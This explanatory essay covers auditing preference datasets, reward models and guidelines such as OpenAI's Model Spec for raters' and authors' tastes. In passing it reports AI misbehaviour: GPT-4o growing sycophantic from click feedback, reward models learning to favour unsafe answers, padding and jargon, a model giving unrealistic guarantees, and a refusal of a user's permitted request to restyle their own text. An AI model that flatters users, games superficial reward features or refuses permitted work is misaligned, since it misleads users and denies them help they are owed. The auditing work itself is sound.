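| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
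| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

A feature can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH. Developers often mix datasets for training, and if two of them reflect equally strong but opposite tastes, an audit of the mixture could find no effect. The model might still learn to joke on prompts like those in one dataset and stay serious on prompts like those in the other.

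The result for sustainability shows why an auditor has to read the examples. Community Alignment's raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. A user who wanted an outfit for a formal event received advice on thrift shopping, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told about renewable energy for web hosts. A political preference, which the result alone might suggest, is less likely because about three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, even where a user has asked about it.

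Movva and colleagues warn that their features are correlated with evaluators' choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model can learn a feature either way. The regression in the third step takes one feature at a time and adjusts only for length, so if two features usually occur together, each can receive credit for the other's effect.

### Changing labels and fitting individual raters

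The method also identifies the pairs in which a feature is strongest, so a developer can act on them. On LMArena, many of the answers that lost for refusing had refused a sexual, violent or otherwise harmful request. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data.

The repaired reward model answered 46.2% of the safety questions correctly on RewardBench 2, a standard test, up from 8.9% before the repair. Random guessing scores 25%, so the original data had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics, didn't change significantly.

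The same correction moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A ranking that depends this heavily on 1,000 votes about refusals is a poor guide for a developer who cares about safety.

Reversing a vote is easier to defend for safety than for taste. A developer can give reasons why an assistant should refuse to help with a crime, even if voters disagree. But if voters prefer headings, reversing their votes only replaces their taste with the developer's. Removing the pairs that differ mainly in headings, or asking users to judge them again, would be more cautious.

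Community Alignment does record who made each choice, so the researchers could also fit a personal weight for each rater, as in the previous section. Raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, although the dataset as a whole strongly favours lists.

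They then tried adjusting a general model to each rater's taste on this one feature. With up to 16 conversations per rater, AUC on the rater's other choices improved by as much as 1.1%. The gain is small, but the approach lets a developer decide which tastes to serve, so an assistant could learn that someone likes paragraphs without also learning to repeat that person's politics.

### An alternative that works on small datasets

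Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues had earlier used language models for the whole task in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). A model reads a pair of answers and the rater's choice between them, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the principles that best reproduce the raters' choices form a short constitution.

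The researchers searched for biases by generating 400 principles and testing the suspicious ones on about 13,000 choices. A preference for numbered lists applied to fewer than a fifth of the pairs in each of two datasets, AlpacaEval and PRISM, but where it applied, it matched 73% of choices in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM. The principle of selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices on LMArena and 58% in PRISM. Probably no rater had that rule in mind, which is one reason to treat the principles as descriptions of the data rather than of anyone's reasoning.

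Different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well. The method is also hard to test on ordinary preferences, because the model that applies the principles may already share those preferences and predict the choices without the principles. So the researchers created datasets with arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and found that the constitutions often recovered the rules.

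Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten leading features per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed LMArena's preferences for unsafe answers and for formatting. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 of their own features and 21 of the others remained significant, so each method had found something that the other hadn't. Inverse Constitutional AI works on far less data, however. Its developers used 65 pairs in one experiment and only nine choices by a single voter in another, too few to train an autoencoder.

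Similar searches can start from a reward model instead of a dataset. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases, test them and refine its proposals. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a widely used reward model, favoured answers with redundant spacing, a bias few auditors would have thought to test for.

### Changing one feature at a time

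A reward model starts as a language model, so its preferences can come from that model as well as from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that ten leading reward models had taken on leanings from the models they were built on. An auditor who finds that a reward model favours formal language therefore can't assume that raters taught it to. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons, but starting from a different language model, would help separate the two influences.

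Counterfactual pairs are the most direct test of a reward model, because the auditor can see whether changing one feature affects the score. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without creature words was less strict, because those outputs could also have differed in other ways.

Keeping everything else the same is difficult. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* using a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two versions would wrongly attribute the increase to the change of first letter.

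They solve this by rewriting the answer twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and this third version also scored −5.6. The second and third versions are both spelled correctly but open differently, so comparing them correctly shows that the vowel makes no difference. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

The correction assumes that the rewriting model makes the same accidental changes whether it adds or removes the feature, and that those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Suppose the model adds a summary whenever it adds headings, and deletes the summary whenever it removes them. Summaries then appear in exactly the rewrites that have headings, and the auditor will mistake a preference for summaries for a preference for headings.

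An auditor can look for such problems by comparing the original answer with the version rewritten twice, since both should have the feature to the same degree. If their scores differ, the rewriting has changed something other than the feature. It also helps to ask someone who doesn't know the test's purpose to list every difference between the answers in a sample of pairs.

Some features can't be separated even in principle. An answer can't be made longer without adding either information or padding. If the longer answer in a pair adds only padding, the pair tests the effect of padding, which isn't the same as the effect of length in ordinary data. This may explain why raters in MultiPref usually chose much longer answers, while people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* usually rejected an answer that was longer only because of padding. Agreement and warmth are also hard to separate, because telling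 users they are right is one way of being warm to them.

### How far do reward models depart from people?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied the double rewrite to five features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced pairs of answers to 100 questions, one answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three paid raters judged each pair for four of the features, but three researchers judged each vagueness pair because the questions required expertise. The researchers then compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork.

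Reward models tended to favour these features, while people leaned slightly against them. The correlation between a feature and the preferred answer averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Reward models preferred the padded answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21%. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39% of pairs.

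Some of that disagreement arises because the raters also disagreed with each other. On the length pairs, the reported agreement among raters implies that all three gave the same verdict on only about one pair in six. Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous one time in four, although the option to declare a tie makes unanimity rarer. A reward model can't reliably match a majority verdict if another three people would often have reached a different one. The overall rates of 60% and 34% are better evidence, since random disagreements tend to average out over many pairs.

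For lists, by contrast, reward models scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. By this measure, the models had learned people's preference accurately, whether or not that preference was a matter of taste.

The share of pairs that a feature wins does not fully predict what training will do, because the size of the score gaps also matters. An auditor should therefore record the average gap and the largest gaps as well as the share.

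Newer reward models have similar faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality ones and found that they still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The researchers also found biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in a particular position. A simple correction to the models' internal calculations reduced some of these biases but not others.

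### Repairing a reward model with added pairs

If a reward model likes jargon too much, a developer can train it on examples in which jargon loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took existing training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed as it was and remained preferred. The paper made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

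Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The improvement was uneven, as the table shows.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 points | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points | −11.0 to +18.7 |
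| Lists | +4.7 points | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. For lists and agreement, the reward models had favoured the feature no more than people did, so training against it may have overcorrected. The added pairs always push in one direction, so before adding them a developer should check that the reward model favours the feature more than users do.

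Extra training data of any kind can improve a reward model, so a repair that adds targeted data should be compared with adding the same amount of ordinary data. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by training three reward models on either targeted pairs or an equal number of ordinary pairs. The models trained on targeted pairs scored 0.3 to 5.3 percentage points higher on two tests of resistance to superficial features. For one reward model, accuracy on the first test rose from 70.2% to 74.8% with ordinary data and to 77.8% with targeted data, so more than half of the improvement was not due to the targeting.

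He and colleagues also tested whether explanations of a reward model's scores were correct. If the explanation is that the model rewards confident wording, adding such wording to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. The researchers trained other models on the results of such tests to give better explanations, but even the best model's explanations passed less than half the time. Some failures may come from poor rewriting of the answers, but a plausible explanation of what a reward model favours still shouldn't count as a finding until someone has tested it.

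### Auditing example answers

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning aren't paired with rejected answers, so an auditor has to find something to compare them with, such as the drafts that editors discarded. Suppose a fifth of the drafts contain a joke, and editors keep 40% of those but 60% of the rest. About 14% of the training examples will then contain a joke.

The editors may have disliked the jokes, or the joking drafts may have contained more mistakes. The auditor can check by looking only at prompts for which a fact-checker has passed at least two drafts. If the editors still tend to keep the plain one, mistakes can't explain the preference. The regression and discovery methods then work as they do for preference data, with the kept draft as the chosen answer. All of this requires the developer to save the rejected drafts.

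The auditor can also compare the writers with one another. If twelve writers each answer the same 50 prompts, the differences between their answers can't come from the prompts. Suppose one writer uses headings in 80% of answers and the others each use them in 25%. If that writer produces a third of the training examples, about 43% of the examples will have headings.

Feedback Forensics can make this kind of comparison because it can measure how two sources differ without a record of which answer someone preferred. Findeis and colleagues used it on the two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from the 2025 leaderboard dispute. On a scale from −1 to 1, the version tuned for LMArena scored 0.97 for being more verbose than the public one and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. An auditor could compare two writers in the same way. The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method don't need votes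 either, so they could suggest traits to measure.

To find a taste that all twelve writers share, the auditor needs answers from outside the team, for instance from people who do the job the assistant is meant to help with.

### Retraining without one group of raters

The methods so far show what the data contain or what a reward model favours. To find out how much a particular group of raters changed the result, a developer can remove that group's judgements, train again and compare the results. Movva and colleagues used the same logic in their relabelling experiment, where they changed a known part of the data and measured the effect on the reward model.

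The invented example of developers and users from the previous section shows what such a test might find. Suppose developers supply a fifth of the comparisons and choose the playful answer 65% of the time, while users supply the rest and choose it 48% of the time. Together they choose it 51.4% of the time. With a β of 0.1, training on all the comparisons would raise the share of playful answers from 10% to about 16%, while training on the users' comparisons alone would lower it to about 5%. The developers' fifth of the data would therefore determine whether the assistant became more playful or less.

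Removing a group also leaves less data, which can itself change a reward model, so the developer should train another model after removing the same number of judgements at random. The developer should train each version several times from different random starting points, because results can vary slightly even on identical data. The group matters if removing it changes the scores on counterfactual pairs by more than the random removals do.

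The test can't reveal a taste that every group shares. It can also mislead if the groups judged different prompts. If only developers judged the coding prompts, removing their judgements removes all the coding data as well as the influence of their taste, so the comparison should use prompts that every group judged.

The cost depends on what the developer retrains. Movva and colleagues trained their reward models on four GPUs, starting from a language model with 3 billion parameters, and found that one with 8 billion generally did no better. Suppose a run like this takes three hours at $2 per GPU-hour, or $24. Testing five groups three times each takes 15 runs. Another 15 runs with random removals and three on the full data bring the total to 33 runs, or about $800. Retraining the assistant would cost far more, because each version would need its own reinforcement learning. A developer could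 limit that expense by using a small assistant and testing only the groups whose removal had changed the reward model.

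## How can guidelines and rubrics be audited for their authors' taste?

Retraining without one group of raters can't reveal a taste that every group got from the same instructions. If developers, users and AI judges all follow a rubric that rewards a friendly tone, leaving out any one group's ratings will change little. An auditor therefore has to examine the instructions as well as the ratings.

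### Where taste hides in the wording

OpenAI's Model Spec is a good text to examine because it is public and includes sample answers labeled as compliant or as violations. The quotations below come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the clauses on warmth or curiosity.

Under the heading "Be warm", OpenAI asks for a "frank, genuine friendliness" that avoids "veering saccharine". In one example, a user is dreading Monday, and all three sample answers sympathise, suggest a small treat and ask about the week ahead. OpenAI approves the one that suggests "a good coffee" and rejects one that suggests "a decadent latte", noting that it isn't subtle. The advice is nearly the same, so the labels mostly reflect someone's taste in tone.

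In an example under "Be curious", a user asks how two apps agree on an encryption key. One sample reply explains the method correctly, and OpenAI calls it a good answer but labels it a violation because of its "dry tone". OpenAI also labels an explanation of why planets orbit the sun a violation, for "accuracy but detachment". A beginner might also find that explanation hard to follow, which would make it less useful, but OpenAI's only stated objection is the detachment.

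The word "natural" is harder to define. In one sample reply to a user who feels sad and asks how the assistant is doing, the assistant says it is a language model without feelings and offers to help. OpenAI objects that this is "not natural or empathetic". People have had only a few years to learn what is natural in a conversation with a machine, so "natural" probably means similar to the conversations the guideline's author enjoys.

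OpenAI also wants refusals that are "never preachy". It approves "I can't write explicit sexual content", followed by an offer of a milder scene, and rejects "I won't engage with content like that" because it might sound judgmental. The offer makes the first reply more useful, but OpenAI objects only to the second reply's tone. A developer could ask users whether "won't" sounds more judgmental than "can't".

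The instructions on length are in tension, with one clause calling for "succinct" answers and another for "thorough and detailed" ones. OpenAI lists reasons for each, including that redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money. Raters still have to decide where a thorough answer becomes long-winded, and two raters who follow the instructions faithfully can draw that line in different places.

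Much of this taste is in the examples rather than the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the examples should also model the desired tone and style, which are hard to convey in prose. An audit of the rules alone would miss these preferences.

### Finding the ground of each clause

An audit of a guideline can proceed in five steps:

1. Class each clause by its ground: accuracy, safety, law, evidence about users, or taste.
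2. Have several people and models apply the text to the same cases, and find where they disagree.
3. Remove or reverse a clause, regrade the same answers and count the changed verdicts.
4. Compare the verdicts with those of the people the assistant serves.
5. Record who changed each clause and why.

Asking how anyone could check the clause helps with the first step. The table applies this question to instructions from the Model Spec, though another auditor might classify some of them differently.

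| Instruction | Likely ground | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a wrong estimate below a right one, however well explained | Accuracy | Compare the estimate with a known figure |
| Don't help anyone make biological weapons | Safety | Ask experts whether the help would make an attack easier |
| Don't violate laws | Law | Find the law that applies |
| Avoid disclaimers, which users may find condescending | Evidence about users | Ask users who haven't seen the rule |
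| Don't explain encryption in a dry tone | Taste | Only people's liking can settle it |

A claim about users counts as evidence only after someone has asked them. Until then, the rule about condescending disclaimers rests on its author's guess, and the auditor should provisionally class it as taste. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the company's principles for teenagers as grounded in developmental science, which gives outsiders research to check them against.

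Many clauses have more than one reason behind them and need to be split. A rule against "excessive hedging" saves the reader's time when it removes an empty phrase, but it affects safety if it also removes a warning about a drug. Someone other than the author should classify the clauses, because authors can usually find a respectable reason for something they like. Readers can do this too. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a 2024 response to the first version of the document, tried to separate differences of preference from mistakes.

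The auditor should also check whether a clause has more authority than the reason for it justifies. In the Model Spec, context alone can override a "guideline", but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. OpenAI gives tone and style as examples of guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level defaults. In the October 2025 text, "Be warm" is a guideline, but "Be curious", whose examples reject the dry tone, is a user-level default. So on paper, a person who writes in a clipped, technical style would still have to ask for a dry answer. An auditor would ask why a preference about tone has the same standing as truthfulness.

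### Applying the text to hard cases

If a clause is clear, different readers should reach the same verdict on the same answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using requests in which two values conflict.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that others had observed in Claude's conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests that force an assistant to trade one value in a pair against the other, plus two versions of each request in which the user leans towards one side. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. After the researchers discarded refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained.

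Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to classify each answer. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. If six models score 5 and six score 1, the standard deviation is about 2, above the threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement.

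In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

To connect disagreement with the guideline, Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

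| Requests (1,000 of each kind) | All five answers passed | All five answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that could pass. For example, when a request seeks risky information that also has a plausible research use, answering breaks a safety principle and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

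A simpler explanation for the failures may be that none of the five models had learned the rule. Even among the requests with the most disagreement, about nine in ten had at least one answer that passed. A cluster of failures is therefore a reason to reread a clause, but it doesn't prove that the clause contradicts another.

The judges' disagreements are more informative about taste. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal compliant, citing a clause that allows polite pushback, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because another clause allows users to have their own material transformed. Both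 clauses plausibly apply, and choosing between them depends on a sense of what is fitting.

The stress test also found gaps in the Spec. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested legal ways of staying safe while others only refused, but the judges passed every answer. The Spec has no guidance for choosing between those answers, so raters can choose according to their own taste.

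Zhang and colleagues sampled values of every kind, so a developer auditing for manner would need to write cases that set warmth against brevity, or playfulness against seriousness. Their method looks for disagreement between models, so it can also miss a leaning that all the models share. For example, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a breach of the Spec's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum, but comparing the models' responses for disagreement could not have revealed it.

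Other studies also suggest that written standards leave room for interpretation. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on more than 100 statements about behaviour and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's instruction to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote detailed rubrics for 28 traits, such as agreeableness and risk aversion. GPT-5.1 used them to judge which levels of a trait would lead someone to the right answer on each of 8,374 test items. Its range matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of items and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%. The mismatches could have come from the rubrics, from GPT-5.1 or from GPT-4o, which had written the items. A developer who relies on fine distinctions in a rubric should first check that the judges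 can make them.

### Removing a clause

Disagreement shows that a clause is open to interpretation, but not how much it affects the results. The auditor can measure the effect by deleting the clause and grading the same answers again. The following example is invented.

An AI judge uses a rubric to compare 300 pairs of answers. The auditor deletes the words "friendly tone" from the rubric, changes nothing else, and has the judge compare the pairs again. The verdict changes on 48 pairs, or 16%. With the words included, the judge had preferred the chattier answer in 39 of those pairs and the less chatty one in the other 9.

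If the clause had nothing to do with chattiness, the 48 changes should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 39 to 9 would occur by chance about once in 65,000 tries. The result also shows that this judge treats "friendly" as close to "chatty", which the author may not have intended, since a short answer can be friendly.

The clause gave chattier answers a net gain of 30 verdicts. Suppose they won 165 of the 300 comparisons with the clause and 135 without it, or 55% and 45%. In the earlier example with a β of 0.1, a 55% preference raised a feature from 10% of answers to 45%, and a 45% preference cut it to 1.5%. If the answers in each pair are otherwise equally good, those two words could determine whether the assistant becomes more or less chatty.

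Some of the 48 changes may be unrelated to the clause, because an AI judge can give different verdicts when it grades the same pair twice. The auditor should also repeat the grading with the original rubric. If 12 verdicts change the second time, roughly a quarter of the 48 may be noise, although noise alone wouldn't produce such a lopsided split. If the rubric awards points towards a pass mark, the auditor also has to adjust the mark after deleting a criterion.

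The test can't show which set of verdicts is better. Users may want friendly answers, in which case the verdicts made with the clause are better. The rest of the rubric may also reflect the same taste, even though 252 verdicts didn't change. Another criterion, such as "engaging", might also reward chattiness, so that deleting either one alone has little effect. The auditor can check by deleting both at once.

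A judge may also reward friendliness without being told to. The auditor can test for this by replacing the clause with an instruction to ignore tone. If another 20 verdicts then switch to the less chatty answer, the judge had probably been favouring chattiness on its own. The auditor can also reverse the clause to ask for a reserved tone, which tests whether the judge follows the instruction at all. If the verdicts barely change, rewriting the rubric won't remove the judge's taste for friendliness, and the developer needs a different judge.

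OpenAI has published material that would suit such tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) divides the Model Spec into 225 clauses and tests them with 596 prompts, each with a short rubric. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. An auditor could delete one clause from the Spec and the rubrics, then regrade the same answers.

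There are fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so the auditor would need to write more for any clause under suspicion. Comparing the raw scores would also help, because a fall from 6 to 5 reverses the verdict but a larger fall from 5 to 3 leaves it unchanged.

Guo and Wolfe checked their rubrics on sample answers that people had labelled as compliant or non-compliant with the Model Spec. Where the rubric-based grades differed from the labels, reviewers worked out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was at fault. This is a sensible check on whether a rubric reflects the Spec, but it can't detect taste in the Spec itself, because the labellers were also judging compliance with the Spec.

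### Asking the people the assistant serves

In the invented example, the two versions of the rubric agree on 252 pairs, so only the other 48 can help determine which version is closer to what users want. The auditor can show those 48 pairs to a sample of users without mentioning the rubric. In the 39 pairs where the clause had favoured the chattier answer, the clause reflected users' taste if they mostly prefer that answer, and worked against them if they mostly prefer the other one.

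OpenAI tried a broader comparison in 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For the new project, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, and they could explain their choices in their native language.

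Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, and ranked four answers to each. GPT-4o wrote one answer, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions about how to respond. Participants explained their rankings, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants didn't read.

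People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of answers, a model ranking at random would have scored 50%, so the agreement is substantial. But some of it may not come from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the text. A useful control would extend the clause removal test to the whole document by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, the Spec would have contributed little to the result.

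OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The automated method missed that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. The researcher's own preferences can also influence the changes drafted this way, and OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants.

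OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change rules with higher authority. The release notes for the September 2025 version credit public input with several improvements but don't list them all. That version also expanded the principles and examples for the assistant's default personality, but the notes don't attribute this to public input.

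We therefore learn more about values than about style from the exercise. OpenAI chose the prompts for their sensitive subjects, and a person who agrees with the Spec about political neutrality may still dislike its idea of warmth. To test the clauses on style, a developer would need to show people pairs of responses like the dry and curious explanations of encryption.

### Recording who changed a clause, and why

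A long guideline rarely has a single author. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to its Model Spec, that dozens of people have written parts of it, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Wide participation makes it less likely that one person's dislike of exclamation marks will become policy, but it also makes any taste that does get in harder to trace, unless someone records who wrote what.

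For each change, the record should include the old and new wording, who proposed the change and who approved it, the reason for it, and the evidence. The record should also cover changes to the examples and to system prompts such as the one that described ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

A change is easier to audit when its reason is stated, as OpenAI's public notes show. In January 2026, the company reduced the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and said it had done so because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Others can question that evidence or ask whether it still holds. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make conversations feel "smoother and more natural", but the notes give no evidence that users had found them unnatural. The company may have such evidence internally. OpenAI did cite user feedback about tone when it updated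 GPT-5.3 in March.

Recording the basis for each clause also shows when a clause is no longer needed. The Model Spec used to include an instruction for models without hidden reasoning to work through hard problems before stating an answer. Newer models learn to do this in training, and OpenAI removed its outdated guidance for the older kind in August 2026. A clause based on taste doesn't become outdated in this way, so unless it is labelled as taste, later editors may keep it because they assume there was once a good reason for it.

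### Who should settle the default manner?

An audit can show that a clause rests on taste, but deleting every such clause would leave the model to follow habits from its training data and the preferences of its raters. Someone therefore has to choose the assistant's manner, and the main candidates are a small design team, the users who rate answers, a representative sample of the public, and each user individually.

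A small team can make an assistant's traits consistent with one another. OpenAI, for instance, had to decide how its assistant should behave when warmth conflicts with honesty. It chose politeness without white lies, because white lies could amount to sycophancy. Separate votes on warmth and honesty wouldn't have settled that conflict. A team can also explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, which nobody can do for an average of millions of clicks.

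Colleagues may have similar tastes and mistake their agreement for evidence. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. Doing so makes the trade-offs clearer, but those people all work for the same company. The team could also publish its choices and test them on outsiders. This would be a good check if the results could lead the team to reverse its decision, but a weak one if the team only used them to improve its explanations.

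If taste is a matter of liking, users are the obvious people to ask for ratings, and they know what they wanted from each answer. However, a click records what someone liked at that moment, and such clicks helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help, but people who can't stand an assistant's manner may stop using it, and a survey of the remaining users would then overstate its popularity. To avoid this, the developer would have to follow up everyone who started using the assistant, including those who left.

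A representative sample of the public includes people whom ratings miss, such as users who never rate a response and people who don't use the assistant but receive letters it writes. OpenAI argues that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. But someone who has never used an assistant may have no settled opinion about its apologies or emoji, and may invent one when asked. A majority vote also leaves the minority with an assistant whose manner they dislike. Developers could let participants use the assistant for a few weeks before deciding, and could offer several defaults where opinion is divided. OpenAI mentions multiple defaults as a possibility for future work.

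Settings avoid the need to choose one style for everyone, because one person can have jokes while another has none. When OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, it wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference", and ChatGPT now lets people adjust its warmth and use of emoji. But someone still decides which settings exist and what their defaults are, and people who don't know that an assistant could be less chatty won't look for the control. Users may also choose a style without knowing its drawbacks. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, training models to be warmer made them less accurate.

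A developer can reduce these problems by showing new users a few sample answers to choose from, and by testing every option for accuracy before offering it. If the developer instead learned each user's preferences from the choices they make while using the assistant, users wouldn't have to pick from a set of options. Both approaches still need a default, because the first answer a new user gets has to be written in some style.

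Where people differ only in taste and the choice does no harm, user settings are the strongest option. A team still has to design the options and choose the defaults, and it can use ratings to find faults without training directly on those ratings. A representative sample of the public can contribute more when a guideline about manner also involves a value. For example, "not preachy" affects how an assistant responds to a request for racist jokes, and people may disagree about that for moral reasons.

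### When a declared taste is legitimate

A developer may choose an assistant's manner simply because the developer likes it, much as a newspaper chooses a house style. A company could sell a cooking assistant with a dry sense of humour without showing that most cooks want one. The choice is legitimate if the company presents it as a choice, checks that it doesn't make the recipes less accurate, safe or useful, and lets people turn the humour off or easily use something else.

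Some people can't choose which assistant they use, such as patients booking through a hospital's system or people claiming benefits through an office that provides one. A declaration isn't enough from the developer of such an assistant, who needs evidence that its manner suits the people who depend on it.

Declaring a taste also means scoring it separately. If a rubric adds points for "engaging" to points for "accurate", a lively answer with an error can outscore a dry one without. Similarly, an overall rate of compliance with the Model Spec counts an answer that is too detached as a failure, just as it does a dishonest one. Guo and Wolfe caution that their overall rates aren't weighted by importance, and they also report results for each section. A separate style score lets a developer see how much accuracy or safety it is giving up for a style it likes.
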